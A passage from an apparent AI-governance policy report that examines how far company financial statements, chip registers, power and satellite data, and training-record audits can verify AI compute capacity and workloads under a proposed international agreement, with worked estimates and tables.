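Suppose the first four premises hold well enough to leave a remainder of 500,000 H100e. That is slightly more than the distance between Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and the top of its range. In a year, at 16-bit precision and 50% of rated speed, this hardware could do:

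500,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds = 7.8 × 10²⁷ operations

At 30% of rated speed the answer would be 4.7 × 10²⁷. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would double either figure.

No firm public figure exists for the largest training run today, and Epoch AI notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The available hardware gives a rough guide. According to Pilz and colleagues, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with a rated speed of 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. A run that used all of it for three months at 50% utilization would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. The remainder could do ten times as much in a year.

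Training runs have grown since then. If the largest ones kept growing at their long-run rate of four- to fivefold a year, one in December 2026 would take about 9 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. The remainder could perform 60 to 90% of that number in a year, so the final premise fails even when the activity of concern is a training run near the frontier.

It fails by a much wider margin if the overseer is worried about smaller runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 500,000 H100e could complete in a little over an hour.

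| Training run to rule out | H100e needed to complete it in a year | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 64 | $1.2 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 6,400 | $115 million |
| 10²⁷ operations | 64,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁸ operations | 640,000 | $11.5 billion |

The table assumes the same precision and utilization, and a price of $18,000 per H100e, which is what a buyer of GB200 systems would pay. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, an analyst would have to account for Alphabet's spending almost to the nearest million dollars, and Alphabet rounds its figures to the million. A limit of 10²⁸ is more realistic, because the corresponding $11.5 billion is a noticeable sum even for a hyperscaler.

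The 500,000 H100e are a measure of uncertainty and may not exist. If they do, they may be scattered among idle or poorly used machines. But Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips jointly carry out one large training run, so an overseer can't dismiss a remainder just because it is spread out.

### Capacity and use are separate questions

Even with a perfect hardware count, the overseer could determine whether the declared total was possible but not what the chips had run.

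Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, which they divide into hidden work on known machines and work on hidden machines. Financial statements help mainly with hidden machines. That could be enough for a rule that only caps how much computing power a company may own, because the overseer doesn't need to verify any claims about use.

Most other rules depend on how the chips are used, and the accounting entries are the same whatever the use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Some accelerators don't run AI, since researchers also use them for work such as climate modeling.

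A developer could use the same rack to train a narrow tool that predicts the shapes of proteins one month and an autonomous agent that plans and carries out long tasks on a computer the next. The rack's purchase price and monthly depreciation would be the same for both projects, and the developer would probably record both as research. If the developer rented the rack, the cloud company would charge the same hourly price for both.

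The size of a project doesn't separate the two either. Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements are large models of the same general type as chatbots. By outside estimates, they used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Meta could move thousands of chips from advertising to its frontier lab without buying anything, so the property note in its financial statements would not change.

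Turning a general model into an agent can also be cheap. The draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ operations. Reaching that limit takes about 56,000 H100-hours at 50% of rated speed, or $90,000 at $1.60 an hour. Developers may spend far more on their best agents, but a thousand times as much would still be only $90 million.

Accounts contain some weak evidence of how companies use computing. Anthropic's filing separated the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, and a company that sells agents will usually mention them to investors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers a check that compares a customer's declared use of computing with its annual reports and other business records. For example, an unusually large amount of computing at a biology laboratory might be a warning sign. The paper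 rates the method's effectiveness as low because a moderately well-funded violator acting alone could defeat it.

Measurements taken at the machines can show more about their use than financial statements can. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, training or running a model. A monitor built from recordings of declared work detected all 188 episodes of prohibited training mixed in with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the recordings used to build it were corrupt, it could miss hidden training.

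Other measurements have their own gaps. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a computing cluster so that an auditor can later compare them with the declared jobs, but it leaves undeclared computing resources outside its scope. Financial statements could help find those resources by pointing the overseer to clusters that have no monitor.

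### The case for using accounts

Financial statements already have safeguards that a new system for declaring AI workloads would take years to acquire. An independent auditor examines a listed company's annual accounts. In the US, the chief executive and chief financial officer also certify each annual and quarterly report, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. A voluntary statement about AI workloads carries no comparable penalty.

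Other parties also record the same transactions. To hide a large purchase completely, a developer might need matching false entries from its chip supplier, server maker, landlord and lender, each of which has its own auditor and its own reasons to keep accurate records.

A mismatch between two sets of records can expose a problem. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $45,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 71,000 GPUs.

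Accounts also go back many years. A company that joins an agreement in 2028 will have published its spending for 2024 to 2027 before it knew what the rules would be. These records are particularly useful because a new agreement has to begin with a count of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can track all new chips from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts. Of the eight treaty proposals they compare, only two include financial intelligence.

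Finally, many employees handle the paperwork. Baker and colleagues list finance, procurement and legal staff among those who might know about an undeclared data center. They estimate that whistleblowers contributed to at least about $2 billion in fines from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023.

These are good reasons to trust the reported totals, but they give less assurance about the number of chips. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company earning $100 billion before tax, that is $5 billion, enough to buy 111,000 GPUs (278,000 H100e). An auditor may well examine much smaller amounts, but has no duty to establish how many accelerators the company bought with its server budget.

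The threat of punishment is also an imperfect deterrent. Epoch AI used a 33% detection rate for corporate fraud as one reference point for its assumption about how much smuggling investigators detect.

More seriously, a developer can make a false declaration about its workloads without falsifying its accounts. If it buys 100,000 GPUs, reports the $4.5 billion cost correctly and then misdescribes what they ran, its auditor has nothing to correct. The penalties for misleading investors discourage developers from misreporting the spending used to estimate capacity, but false declarations of use would need separate penalties.

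### What closer access would add

Most of the uncertainty about capacity comes from working with published totals. An overseer with legal access to the underlying records could replace many assumptions with counts. Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods that the US could introduce within about a year for exported chips.

| Method | What it checks | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Who received the chips | Low |
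| Inspecting serial numbers on site | Whether the chips are where the records place them | High |
| Asking owners to return randomly chosen chips | Whether the owner still has them | High |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Roughly where the chip is | High |
| Auditing cloud companies' logs and bills | How much computation each customer received | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Low |

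The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not trial results. The two methods closest to reading financial statements, the first and the last, have the lowest ratings.

An asset register with serial numbers would improve the capacity estimate most. Shavit proposed a directory that records each chip's owner, starting at the factory. Whoever last held a chip would be responsible if it went missing, and owners would report resales and damage. The overseer would no longer have to estimate chip prices, the share of capex spent on AI or when old machines were retired.

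Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If a fraction q of the chips on a register is missing, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in a random sample of n is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the registered chips are missing, checking a sample of 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and if only 1% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 230. These sample sizes are nearly the same whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. Sampling only tests chips on the register, so to find chips the owner never listed, the overseer has to compare the register with the manufacturer's records of all its shipments.

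Existing records are not good enough to confirm declared AI workloads. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the US export control agency has the quantities listed on license applications and shipping filings. These show cumulative shipments, not current stock, and the general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs.

Inspectors cannot rely on labels alone either. In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to smuggle chips to China and using non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors read the equipment's serial numbers and also check that it works.

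Lenders and landlords could provide a second set of records. A lender that has taken GPUs as security has a financial reason to know that they exist, and its files may list the equipment. A landlord knows when it handed over each hall and how much power it supplied. An overseer could also require a developer to name every cloud company and special-purpose vehicle whose chips it used, whether or not accounting rules require consolidation. If the list were complete, it would make payments through intermediaries much easier to follow.

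Cloud companies' internal records would help check such a list. In the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the provider calculates each customer's computation from the number of chips, their rated speed, the time in use and the utilization. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations. A provider that had only billing records and assumed 50% utilization would report 3.8 × 10²⁶. Providers would also have to share information, because a customer could otherwise stay below a limit by dividing its work among several of them.

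Power and site data can then test whether the registered chips account for a whole facility. A register of 100,000 B200 GPUs implies about 208 megawatts of IT power. If the computing equipment at the site steadily drew 250 megawatts, the extra 42 megawatts could run about 20,000 more GPUs. A reading of 208 megawatts or less would be weaker evidence that the register was complete, because machines often draw less than their rated power.

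Satellite images can help find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. A remainder of 500,000 H100e in GB200 systems would need more than 400 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide in one place. Combining financial accounts with a search for sites could therefore rule out a single hidden campus of that size, though neither method would rule out many small ones.

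None of these records would prove what the chips ran. To check this, Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of the data and settings behind each run. Inspectors would choose a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training on machines that both sides trust, to confirm that the recorded data and settings produce the snapshot. By his calculation, checking 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations at a company with 100,000 chips.

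That calculation assumes that the chips keep logs nobody can forge and that inspectors can recognize a fabricated training record, a problem Shavit left open. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centers immediately if governments gave them access, but that most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research first.
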